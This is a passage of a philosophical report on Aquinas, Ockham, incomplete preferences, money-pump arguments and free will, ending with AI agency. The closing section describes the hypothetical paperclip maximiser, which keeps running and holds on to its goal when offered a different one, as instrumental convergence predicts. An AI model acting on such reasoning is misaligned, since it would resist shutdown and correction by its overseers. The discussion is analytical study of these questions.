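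Suppose some diners see, with full attention, that taking a second portion of pudding is worse, and take it anyway. This would be evidence against the view that people always choose in line with their final judgments, but not against the guise of the good, because the diners still want the pudding for something good about it, its taste.

It is less clear whether he takes the pudding for the sake of his happiness. Aquinas argues that anyone who gets something he thinks good considers himself nearer to happiness, because each added good brings him closer to the perfect good. But this is true only if he loses nothing in exchange. The patient who believes that the harm a cake does to his health will outweigh the pleasure it gives him does not consider himself nearer to happiness when he eats it.

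Aquinas also connects the cake with happiness in a weaker way. A person can want a thing as a means to happiness or because it resembles happiness. Any pleasure resembles, closely or distantly, the delight of complete happiness, and Aquinas says that even people who want to sin are aiming at happiness in this sense. This connection is loose, like that between a painting and the posters of it that a man keeps buying with the money he is saving for the original. He wants the posters because of the painting, but each one he buys leaves him further from owning it.

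### The believer who expects to be punished

Anselm thought that the devil could not have sinned if he had been certain of his punishment. William of Ockham thought that such certainty does not stop people. In a passage that Braekman quotes, Ockham says that some believers thought they could reach happiness if they did not sin, but chose to sin despite knowing or believing that they would be punished for ever. He concludes that they must have willed against happiness. He thinks that nobody would sin if people necessarily willed the last end.

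Many sinners of this kind probably expect to repent in time and so do not believe that the punishment is certain. Others may be like the incontinent man, who knows about the penalty in general but does not apply it to what he is about to do. Ockham could grant both points, since he needs only a few people who sin while believing in the penalty and having it clearly in mind.

Aquinas has a reply that would also cover people who act against their own happiness. He says that someone can scorn what happiness really consists in without scorning happiness itself. Similarly, a man can snub a stranger on a train without meaning to snub his new employer, even if the stranger is his new employer. The sinner wants happiness but looks for it in the wrong place, treating some passing thing as if it were the perfect good.

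This describes a miser well. It is less convincing about a believer who spends one night with someone else's wife, because he knows what his religion says about happiness and is unlikely to think that the night will make his life complete.

Aquinas also has to explain how anyone can be to blame if everybody is after the same good thing. He answers that each desire for happiness combines a natural inclination, which is always right, with the person's own view of where happiness lies, which can be mistaken. Nobody can avoid wanting happiness in some way, but people can fail to want it as they should. Even someone who looks for it in the right place can go about it wrongly, like a man who steals to give alms and earn a place in heaven.

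Ockham's inference is also doubtful. A smoker may light a cigarette believing that smoking will shorten his life, but he does not will against a long life, since he would be delighted to learn that smoking would not shorten it. To infer that someone who chooses an act that sacrifices happiness wills against happiness, Ockham needs a principle about what people will when they know the consequences, and he states one in another argument.

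### Wanting not to exist

That argument concerns people who end their own lives. With its steps written out, it runs:

1. Whoever can effectively will something can also will what he knows or believes to follow from it.
2. Some people who had the use of reason have killed themselves or exposed themselves to death, so a person can effectively will not to exist.
3. A person can know that if he does not exist, he is not happy.
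4. So he can will not to be happy.
5. So he can will against happiness.

Ockham uses "effectively" to mean that the person has the kind of will that leads to action, not just an idle wish. His conclusion goes beyond that of Scotus, who asserted only that people can refrain from willing happiness.

Step 2 is weaker than Ockham thought. Doctors now know that suicidal crises usually pass and often come with an illness that distorts how a person sees her life and future. Suicides are therefore poor evidence of what people choose when they see their situation clearly. But Ockham also mentions people who exposed themselves to death, and some of them, such as soldiers, were not in despair.

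Step 1 can mean that a person can accept a consequence of what she chooses, or that she can want that consequence for itself. A woman who has a tooth out knows that it will hurt and can accept the pain, but it does not follow that she can want the pain for itself. On the first reading, step 1 is true, but the argument shows only that a person can accept the loss of happiness. To show that someone can reject happiness itself, Ockham would need the principle that a person can want each consequence in the same way that she wants the thing it follows from, and the woman at the dentist is a counterexample.

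Aquinas had considered the same case about seventy years earlier, and his answer depends on a similar distinction. Existing is good in itself, he says, but misery can make it hateful. A person who wants not to exist wants it because it would remove her misery, not because it would take away her existence. Being free of something bad is a good, so she still wants nonexistence as a good.

He argues that nobody can see misery itself as good, because it has the very character of complete evil. People can mistake a white thing for a black one, but they can't think that whiteness is blackness. In the same way, they can think that a bad thing is good, but not that badness is goodness.

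This is enough to defend the claim that nobody wills misery for its own sake. Ockham's argument does not conflict with that claim, because someone who does not exist is neither happy nor miserable. Aquinas needs more to defend the claim that people do everything for the sake of happiness, and to support it he says that "to avoid misery and to desire happiness come to the same thing."

Avoiding pain is not always the same as living well. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache does both, because she will be there to enjoy the afternoon. Death ends misery without putting anything better in its place. Aquinas reports this difficulty in the objection he is answering, that only the living can be happy. His reply shows that a person in despair wants relief, which is a good, but not that she wants a condition in which she lacks nothing, which is how he defines happiness.

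He separately addresses people who chose to die for their country, or to avoid doing something shameful, without hoping for an afterlife. He says they found their happiness in the act itself, because they wanted above all to perform a perfect act of virtue. Aristotle gave a similar explanation, which Pasnau calls startlingly egoistic because it has such a man dying for a last great burst of glory.

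A soldier who dies to save his friends would probably say that he was thinking about them. Aquinas accounts for this better in the *Summa*, where he compares the citizen to a hand, which naturally exposes itself to a blow to protect the body. He says that people naturally love the whole to which they belong more than themselves. Pasnau doubts that Aquinas can use this comparison, because a hand belongs to a single living substance, and in Aquinas's metaphysics neither the human species nor the universe is such a substance. Scotus denied outright that people who die for their country do so out of self-interest. If he is right, soldiers are better evidence than people in despair that someone can knowingly give up his own happiness, though soldiers too act for the sake of something good.

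### Wanting what looks bad

None of these cases refutes the guise of the good. The tempted diner wants pleasure, the person in despair wants relief, and the soldier wants his friends to live. But some philosophers today think people can want things they see nothing good in.

Augustine confessed to an act that seems to go against his own happiness. As a boy he stole some pears, although he had plenty of better ones of his own, and he says he enjoyed only the theft. Aquinas replies, following Augustine's suggestion, that breaking the law resembled freedom. The boy was like a captive who imitates a free man by getting away with something forbidden.

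Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account of practical reasoning Hoffmann and Michon use, said much the same in *Intention* (1957) about Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good." She thought we can understand him if the good he sees in evil is the liberty of a will that submits to nobody. But if a man said he wanted a saucer of mud, and that nothing about it pleased him or was useful, we would not understand what he meant by wanting it.

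Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that people can be attracted to what they think bad and fail to be attracted to what they think good. Someone who is exhausted or in despair may see how much good she could do and feel no desire to do it. This is true, but it is compatible with the guise of the good, the claim that people want only what seems good to them in some way. That claim does not imply that they want everything they think good. Aquinas also thinks that a good must seem suitable to someone before it moves them. Stocker's examples of spite are more relevant, because a spiteful man wants to hurt someone *because* it is bad for her. A defender of the guise of the good can reply that he sees something satisfying in hurting her.

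In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman objected to this kind of defence. He argued that to desire something is to regard it as something to be brought about, which a person can do without thinking it good. In moods such as silliness and despair, people even want things *because* they seem bad. Velleman complained that Anscombe's Satan is too soft, since he too turns out to be pursuing the good.

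Joseph Raz defended the thesis in *On the Guise of the Good* (2010) by connecting it with reasons. People who act intentionally act for what they take to be reasons, and a fact is a reason for an act only if it shows that the act is good in some way. So they must believe that what they do is good in some way. The argument is valid, but someone who agrees with Velleman will reject the connection between reasons and goodness, at least as a description of how people in certain moods see their own reasons.

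Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Appearances of the Good* (2007) that what a person wants must look good to her, but that she need not believe it is good. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows that they are equal. In the same way, something can look good to a person who believes that it is not. This helps explain temptation, because a second portion of pudding can still look good to a diner who judges that he should leave it. To explain what someone wants in a black mood, Tenenbaum would have to find some point of view from which it looks good, perhaps because it seems to suit a world in which nothing matters. But if an answer like that is always available, the thesis may be true only because its defenders will count anything as good.

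### How little "good" can mean

Ockham raised this suspicion in the fourteenth century. Braekman explains that he distinguished two senses of "good": what is honourable, useful or pleasant, and simply what someone wills or could will. Ockham agrees that people will only what is good in the second sense, but this is like saying that the eye can see only what is visible. The claim then has no possible counterexample and is uninformative.

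Ockham says that people can will something that neither is nor appears good in the first sense of the word. His example is someone who worships foreign gods while judging that doing so is wrong. He argues that if she could not will this, she could not sin by doing it and would deserve no credit for refusing.

The example shows that people can will what they judge to be wrong. Aquinas would agree, since the incontinent man knows that fornication is unlawful. But the example does not show that the woman sees nothing useful or pleasant in worshipping the gods, since she may hope that they will send rain. Braekman reads Ockham as concerned only with moral good, and as not denying that a sinner may find the act pleasant. On this reading, Ockham and Aquinas disagree here mostly about the meaning of "good". Pasnau reads Ockham more radically, as holding that the will can choose something bad that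 has no appearance of good.

The thesis is false if "good" means morally right, and empty if it means "able to be wanted". Aquinas needs a meaning in between, where a person sees a thing as good if something about it strikes her as pleasant, useful, honourable or otherwise worth having. This makes the thesis testable, because if a feature explains why someone wants a thing, removing that feature should weaken the desire. Augustine says in the *Confessions* that he would not have stolen the pears alone, which is some evidence that his friends' company was part of what attracted him. He might have found instead that he would have stolen them anyway. A defender who says "he wanted to feel free" about every pointless act, without such evidence, makes the thesis empty again.

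In this middle sense, the thesis is true of nearly everything people do, though perhaps not of everything they do in the moods Velleman describes. Aquinas's claim about misery is safer, but partly because of how he defines misery. If misery is by definition bad in every respect, nobody can see it as good, and no case could count against the claim.

Taking "good" in its emptiest sense, "able to be wanted", would seriously damage the main argument. A partial good would then be something a person can want in one respect and reject in another, so saying that she can reject it because it is only partly good would mean that she can reject it because she can reject it. The woman's lost evenings would no longer explain how she can decline the job. The claim that nobody can reject the perfect good would also be circular, because "perfect good" would just mean something that nobody can reject.

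If the middle meaning has a few exceptions, the damage to Aquinas's position is smaller and mainly affects his claim about happiness. He argues that because a perfect good has no bad side, people cannot reject it. But someone who can want a thing because it is bad might also reject a perfect good because it is good. The exceptions do not support the view that partial goods compel choice. If people can sometimes act without seeing any good in what they do, partial goods have even less power over them than Aquinas thought, although such an act would not be the reasoned choice he wanted to defend.

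## A complete utility function, and a ranking with gaps

When the patient calmly ranks his health above sweets, his ranking seems to settle what he will do. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, describes such rankings exactly. Its standard form also assumes that a rational person can rank any two options. If that is right, a rational musician could never be stuck between two careers in the way Raz and Chang describe, because one career would be better for her or the two would tie exactly.

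### The completeness axiom

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, can describe a person's preferences. Their options include lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, as an operation does if it succeeds nine times in ten. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Some utility function describes a person as always preferring the higher expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms. In substance, the list in Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) is:

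- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries X and Y, she likes X at least as much as Y, or she likes Y at least as much as X, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after we mix both of them with the same chance of some third lottery.
- *Continuity.* If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

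Let X ≽ Y mean that an agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, she prefers X. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, she is indifferent between them. If neither holds, her ranking has a gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were cautious about assuming that preferences are complete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes them asking readers to accept "for the moment" a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". The mathematician Robert Aumann later called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes.

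*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of the completeness axiom, that people do choose in the end. The musician will end up with some career, but she may have chosen it arbitrarily, so her choice does not show that she preferred it or was indifferent. Defining preference as whatever a person chooses does not automatically make completeness true either. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, the axiom then amounts to the claim that her choices stay the same over time and when irrelevant details change. Psychologists have found that people's choices vary over short periods, and vary systematically with the way someone presents the options.

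Forcing people to choose can also hide gaps in their rankings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare options to help align AI systems generally have to state a preference and can't answer that the options are incomparable.

A person can, however, have a complete ranking without having thought about every pair of options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without having stored every sum. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. So the musician has a gap in her ranking if she would still not rank the two careers after comparing them, but not just because she hasn't considered the matter yet.

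### Two senses of "complete"

A complete ranking compares every pair of options. When Aquinas calls happiness a complete good, he means it lacks nothing a person could want. A utility function is complete in the first sense, and this implies nothing about the second.

A complete ranking need not include a perfect good. A prisoner may be able to rank every meal the kitchen serves, even though every meal lacks a great deal. A complete ranking may not even have a top. Someone who always prefers more money to less can rank any two sums, but there is always a larger sum. Conversely, a believer whose ranking has gaps, because she cannot rank law against music, might still recognise God as a perfect good and put God above everything else.

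An option at the top of a complete ranking need not be a perfect good. If a shopper cares only about price, her utility function ranks nothing above free soup, but the soup lacks most of what makes a life good. The function measures only what she cares about, whereas Aquinas's perfect good has to include every good.

An agent with a complete utility function therefore does not necessarily have a complete good before it, so Aquinas's argument does not show that the agent cannot refuse its best option. If the agent cannot refuse that option, it is because the option ranks highest.

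### The patient's choice in numbers

Suppose the patient is choosing between two diets and scores each from 0 to 10 for health and for pleasure. Diet A is strict and scores 8 for health and 3 for pleasure, or (8, 3). Diet B allows sweets and scores (4, 7). If health has a weight of 0.6 and pleasure 0.4, A's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, and B's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2. A patient who maximises this total must take A.

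Diet A is a partial good, and the patient knows it, because the total already accounts for the pleasure A lacks. Aquinas argues that because a person can see what a good lacks, she can set that good aside. This patient sees what A lacks, but he cannot set A aside and still maximise the total.

A ranks above B only because of the weights. If health has weight *w* and pleasure has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 3 + 5*w* and B's is 7 − 3*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 0.5, so A has the higher total if health gets more than half the weight, and B does if health gets less.

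Now suppose the patient has no fixed weights. He cares about both health and pleasure, but nothing he cares about determines how much pleasure a point of health is worth. A is better for health, B is better for pleasure, and neither is better overall. He can reasonably set either diet aside for the reason Aquinas gives, that it lacks something.

His ranking can have a gap here even if he has some idea of the weights. If he is sure only that health should count for between 0.4 and 0.7, A ranks higher at some of those weights and B at others. If he narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.7, A ranks higher at every weight, and the gap closes although he still has no exact weight.

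Then the doctor tells him about diet C, which scores (9, 8).

| Diet | Health | Pleasure | Total if *w* = 0.6 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

C beats the others at every weight because it has the highest score for both health and pleasure. As far as these scores go, the patient has no reason to take anything else. C is still a partial good, because it falls one point short on health and two on pleasure, and it doesn't give him a friend. But as with the excellent cup of tea that cost nothing, he would not get what is missing by refusing it.

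This is awkward for Aquinas, because even a patient with no fixed weights has no reasonable alternative to C. Aquinas could reply that C has this advantage only because the other diets are so poor. If the doctor adds diet D at (5, 10), the patient again has a reason to refuse C. If a diet scored (10, 10), no addition to the list could beat it on either score. In this model, only an option that lacks nothing is sure to remain unbeaten whatever else is on offer. That is close to Aquinas's claim that only a perfect good compels the will by itself.

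But this reply works equally well for the patient *with* fixed weights. He must take A when the only alternative is B, but he drops A as soon as the doctor mentions C, so A does not compel him by itself either. The comparison between the options settles his choice, and Aquinas's claim about single objects leaves that comparison out.

Aquinas could also say that the patient can consider C in some further respect. If C is expensive and he would like to spend the money on his daughter's wedding, C is no longer best in every respect that matters to him. People can often find such a respect, but it has to be one they care about. If the patient doesn't mind what colour his food is, the fact that C is beige gives him no reason to refuse it.

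### Many utility functions at once

We can describe the patient without fixed weights by giving him a set of utility functions. Call the set *U*. Then

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in *U*,

with expected utilities in place of utilities if x and y are lotteries. He prefers x to y if every function in the set ranks x at least as high as y and at least one ranks it higher. If one function favours x and another favours y, he has a gap.

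Two functions are enough in the patient's case, one that counts only health and one that counts only pleasure. If C scores at least as high as A on both, it also scores at least as high on any weighted total of the two, so adding the weighted totals to the set would not change the ranking.

Economists can give up the completeness axiom, which says that a person can compare every pair of options, and keep most of the mathematics of utility theory. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without this axiom. Two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as the two scores do here. *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, shows that a set of utility functions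 can represent a person's preferences when the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and the possible prizes form a compact space, such as all the sums from nothing to a thousand dollars.

These theorems are not about Aquinas, who used no numbers. Only for comparison, this report treats each utility function as one of the respects in which he thinks a thing can be good. The analogy captures his idea that a person can set a good aside by attending to a respect in which it falls short. It fits less well in two ways. First, Aquinas asks what a single object lacks, while the functions only compare one object with another. Second, a person who deliberates may think of a new respect halfway through, as Hoffmann and Michon's traveller does when she remembers her family, but the set *U* stays fixed.

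In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if the chooser judges it no worse than any other. A plainer word for maximal is "unbeaten". If the patient can choose only between A and B, which his ranking doesn't compare, both are unbeaten and neither is optimal. If he can also choose C, then C is optimal.

In the teaching slides *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray imagines someone who cannot compare saving a life with winning either of two sums of money, one slightly larger than the other. None of the three options is optimal for her, but saving the life and winning the larger sum are both unbeaten. She can rule out the smaller sum without settling how much a life is worth.

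Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without finding an optimal option. He also points out, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

If Sen is right, the patient can decide to follow diet B because he ranks no other diet above it, without concluding that B is best. A critic who says that judgments about what is best compel our choices cannot explain this choice by such a judgment, because the patient made none. The critic may still be a determinist, since the patient's choice could be fully caused even though his ranking is incomplete.

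### Swapping a good diet for a worse one

Some philosophers argue that gaps are irrational because a person who has them can trade her way to a loss. They use a *money pump*, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave her with less than she could have kept for free. Gustafsson introduces the idea with circular preferences. In 1955, a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers that to the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, she has her first contract back and has lost $60.

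The patient can lose something too, even though his preferences are not circular. Suppose he is on an improved version of diet A that scores (8.5, 3), and the clinic offers to swap it for B. The improved diet is better for his health and B is more pleasant, so he may accept. The clinic then offers to swap B for the original diet A. Each is again better in one way, so he may accept this swap too. He now has (8, 3) when he could have kept (8.5, 3), so he has given up half a point of health for nothing. With fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, he would have refused the first swap, because the improved diet totals 6.3 and B only 5.2.

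The patient may also stop after the first swap, in which case he has merely exchanged one unbeaten diet for another. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the two swaps a poor scheme for exploiting anybody, and he constructs a longer series to remove the escape. The patient again starts with the improved diet. He knows all the offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. The clinic offers him the original diet A, (8, 3).
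2. If he refuses, it offers a poorer version of A, (7.5, 3).
3. If he refuses again, it offers B, (4, 7).
4. If he refuses that too, it offers a poorer version of B, (4, 6.5).

If he refuses everything, he keeps (8.5, 3). Gustafsson assumes that a rational person does not pass up an option if doing so could lead, through permissible later choices, to something worse and could not lead to anything she prefers.

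The patient works backwards from the fourth offer, where he may either keep his diet or take the poorer B, since he prefers neither to the other. At the third offer, then, refusing B could leave him with the poorer B and could not get him anything he prefers to B, so he would accept. At the second offer, he is in effect choosing between B and the poorer A, and he may take either. So at the first offer, refusing A could leave him with the poorer A and could not get him anything he prefers to A. He accepts A, which is worse than the diet he started with, without ever going against his preferences.

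A good deal depends on this argument. As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume that preferences are complete.

### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

Thornley replies that a person with gaps can protect himself by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. The patient who swapped the improved diet for B would then keep B, which is unbeaten, and refuse to swap it for the original A, because A is worse than the diet he gave up. In the longer series, he would refuse the poorer A after turning down A, and the poorer B after turning down B. Since refusing no longer exposes him to anything worse, he has no reason to accept the first offer.

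Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against his preferences, given that his strict preferences are transitive, he knows which offers are coming and he can predict his own later choices. Suppose he has turned down X and must now choose between P and Q. The rule forbids P only if X is better than P, and obeying it would go against his preferences only if P is better than Q. Then X is better than both, and an agent who foresaw this choice would not have turned down X.

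In a comment on Thornley's proposal, Gustafsson answers that the patient has no reason to refuse A at the second swap, because the improved diet is no longer available and the only alternative left, B, is not better than A. Gustafsson relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still get. He defends the principle in his book by comparing lost opportunities with sunk costs. The patient should not refuse A merely because he once had something better, just as a man who is bored at a concert should not stay merely because the ticket was expensive.

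The comparison is not exact, because staying for the sake of the ticket goes against what the man at the concert wants, while the patient has no preference between A and B. The patient needs some way to choose, and a rule that saves him from losses is surely no worse than tossing a coin. Gustafsson is right that the patient gains nothing from the rule at the moment he applies it. The gain appears only over the whole series of choices, so the dispute is largely about whether rationality applies to whole series or to one choice at a time. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also argues that a person can have incomplete preferences and be rational over time, and that the link between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is less simple than decision theorists usually assume.

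Gustafsson's precaution also seems too strict for a patient who knows that he follows the rule. It requires him to guard against every later choice he would be *permitted* to make, even one he is certain he will not make. Gustafsson answers that such a patient might still break his rule, and since breaking it would not be irrational, the mistake would have to be the first swap. But this answer again relies on the principle that only the remaining options matter. If a patient had good grounds for expecting to stop at B and then swapped it for A, most people would say he went wrong at the second swap.

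Petersen formalizes a related rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Among the plans now acceptable to it, the agent may pick any that was not previously worse than another of those plans. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proofs require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

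A further worry is that the rule fills in the gaps in the patient's ranking. After trading the improved diet for B, he will always refuse A in favour of B, just as he would if he preferred B. Gustafsson could use this, because he argues that if a person has to change her preferences to escape a money pump, the original preferences were irrational.

Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it could just as acceptably have set off towards the water. Likewise, the patient could just as acceptably have kept the improved diet. Petersen also considers agents who do not know what choices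 lie ahead. He proves that no gaps close in practice for these agents unless new options appear, and that when they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

These results cover agents whose preferences have gaps but no circles. Real people's preferences may not fit that description. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of incomplete and intransitive preferences together in experimental data, and notes that theories built on sets of utility functions give up completeness but keep transitivity. If someone's strict preferences run in a circle, the dean can still charge her $20 each time.

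### What kind of "must"

The patient with fixed weights *must* take A over B, but that can mean several things.

It may be true by definition that someone who maximises a utility function must choose the option it ranks highest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which we can describe a person as maximising such a function, and the function summarises preferences the person already has. If the patient takes B, we conclude that we had his weights wrong or that he does not maximise anything. The function does not cause him to take A. He must take A only if he is maximising that function, and this "must" is conditional in the same way as the one in Aquinas's example of the runner.

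Gustafsson instead treats the axioms as requirements of rationality. People can break such requirements, as the professor does, and are open to criticism when they do. So the patient can rank A above B and still take B, though doing so would be irrational.

Thornley points out that writers on AI safety have often drawn a different conclusion from money pumps, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axioms. This prediction needs evidence about how such agents behave. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) cites research in which language models often violated axioms of rational choice, though less often when they did more reasoning before answering. Andrews also cites work showing that money pumps can exploit these models' intransitive preferences. The findings suggest that more reasoning brings models closer to the axioms in general, but they don't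 show that every gap in the models' rankings will close.

Aquinas has a different kind of necessity in mind from any of these. He holds that a person who sees a perfect good is unable to will its opposite, not that willing it would be unreasonable. If "must" expresses only a norm, a patient who must take A is no counterexample to Aquinas's claim that partial goods do not move the will of necessity. The patient would be a counterexample only if his ranking produced his choice and left him unable to choose otherwise. Utility theory doesn't establish whether a ranking does that, because it describes the order of a person's preferences, not how they lead to action.

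The norm still matters to Aquinas, because he wants free choices to be reasonable. If rationality requires completeness and the woman with the job offer has ranked accepting above declining, she may be able to decline, but only irrationally. If rationality doesn't require completeness, her ranking may have a gap between the salary and her evenings, and she can then decline for the sake of her evenings without being irrational. We can't tell from a set of utility functions whether she or something else in her history closes the gap, because that is a question about causes.

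## Animals, clocks and AI systems

An agent that always follows its ranking isn't necessarily choosing in Aquinas's sense. He thought that some things, such as animals and machines, act in an orderly and even clever way without choosing.

### The sheep and the clock

In *De veritate* Aquinas says that a sheep that sees a wolf must fear it and flee, and that an angry dog must bark and give chase. Nobody forces the sheep to run. It acts on its own judgment and would stay if it judged differently, so Aquinas allows animals "a sort of conditional freedom". But nature determines the sheep's judgment, and therefore its flight.

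He thinks people are different because they can judge their own judgments. To do that, a person has to know the reasons for her judgment. A shepherd who sees the wolf and wants to run can ask whether his own safety matters more than the flock's. The sheep cannot reconsider its judgment because it does not know why it judges as it does.

An objector in *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will* describes a hound that chases a stag to a crossroads, sniffs at two of the roads and finds no scent. It then runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies straight at the target as though it could aim, but the archer aimed it. He says the same of clocks and other engines, whose orderly movements come from their makers' reason. In his view, God similarly gave the hound's nature its order. As evidence, he says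 that all animals of one kind always act alike.

That evidence is poor, since dogs differ, and Aquinas says that animals learn from beatings and rewards. Having a maker cannot rule out choice either, because he believes that God made human reason too. The more important difference between clockmaker and clock is that only the clockmaker knows why the wheels turn as they do and could have arranged them differently.

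Together, the two passages suggest testing whether an agent can assess its own judgment and whether it can see what it is pursuing in another way, as the patient can see a strict diet as either healthy or dull. A program that checks and corrects its answers meets part of this test. But if it checks every answer against a standard it cannot assess, that standard may determine its conduct as firmly as fear determines the sheep's. MacDonald's reading of Aquinas faced the same difficulty.

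### Three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a test that is easier to pass. He says that an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the intention it would have acted in similar circumstances too.

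List tests whether a system meets them by asking whether we explain it best by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat fails this test. We could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good. List thinks the same of a chess computer, which we can describe as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. If a system is too complex to explain in this way in practice, he thinks we have the same sort of reason to credit it with free will as we have with people.

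List argues that a computer running a deterministic program may still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one next step may be possible given the exact state of every circuit, but several actions may be possible given only what the system believes and wants. He thinks this second level is the one that matters for free will. He also thinks a free agent can be predictable. His friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses his order.

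Aquinas would find the first and third conditions too weak. The sheep meets both, since it acts towards a goal and its fear makes the difference to whether it runs. But it does not control the judgment behind the fear, and none of List's conditions requires such control. List thinks it plausible that great apes have free will.

The second condition is closer to Aquinas's view, since he also requires real alternatives. But a description can leave several actions open because it omits the details that settle which one will happen. A timetable that gives only the hour leaves open the minute at which a train will depart, though the train has no choice. List would answer that a train is not an agent and that the omitted details belong to the wrong level of description. Aquinas would still ask whether the agent itself settles which action happens.

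Their disagreement is also partly verbal. Aquinas is looking for the power that makes it sensible to praise, blame and advise people. List treats moral responsibility as a further matter that requires moral understanding, which he thinks other animals largely lack. So he could agree with Aquinas that the sheep is not to blame for running away.

### Ends that come from outside

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, applies Aquinas's philosophy to AI, though he asks about virtue and not free choice. He thinks an AI system could have virtues in a thin sense, as stable dispositions that make an agent better at using some power it has. His example is a text-correction program that begins to recognise irregular verbs that were not in its dictionary. He is also willing to speak of "machine" prudence in a system that makes sound judgments about medical treatment.

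He denies that an AI system could have human virtues. A human being is by nature directed to happiness, and can discover that end and freely choose it. In his view, engineers impose a direction on an AI system through its program, much as the archer gives Aquinas's arrow its direction.

Training makes this comparison less exact, because a system can acquire dispositions that nobody wrote into it. Tabaczek replies that these dispositions still depend on what the engineers put in. He adds that an AI system is a collection of parts, whereas a living thing is a single substance with ends of its own. His argument depends mostly on this second claim, because people also get many of their aims from others, such as parents and teachers. The second claim in turn depends on Aquinas's metaphysics, including an immaterial soul, so a reader who doubts that metaphysics will need another reason to think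 no machine could pass Aquinas's test.

### An agent that wants only paperclips

Writers on AI safety have often imagined a much simpler agent, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Steve Omohundro argued from microeconomics in 2008 that efficient goal-directed systems would share certain sub-goals, whatever their main goal. Nick Bostrom later restated the reasoning as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. One of these sub-goals is to keep running. The agent need not value its own existence to have this sub-goal, because it will usually make more paperclips if it is running than if it is switched off.

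An agent whose goal is to make paperclips also has reason to keep that goal. Suppose someone suggests to it that preserving ecosystems would be a better aim. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains that the agent still has its old goal when it considers the suggestion, so it will ask "which goal leads to the greatest number of paperclips?" It will probably keep the old goal.

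Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from this that we should not expect a very intelligent system to realise that making paperclips is pointless and take up something more worthwhile.

This agent fails half of Aquinas's test. It can reassess its plans, for instance when it notices that a factory uses too much steel. But it counts the steel as a cost only because steel makes paperclips, and it has no other point of view from which to judge paperclips themselves. Aquinas says that a physician takes health as a starting point and does not choose it, but that someone who has care of the patient's soul can choose between health and sickness. A physician can therefore set health aside by thinking of something he wants more. There is nothing the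 paperclip maximiser wants more than paperclips, so it is like Anselm's angel with a single will. Its goal is still a very partial good, and it keeps to that goal only because it has no other.

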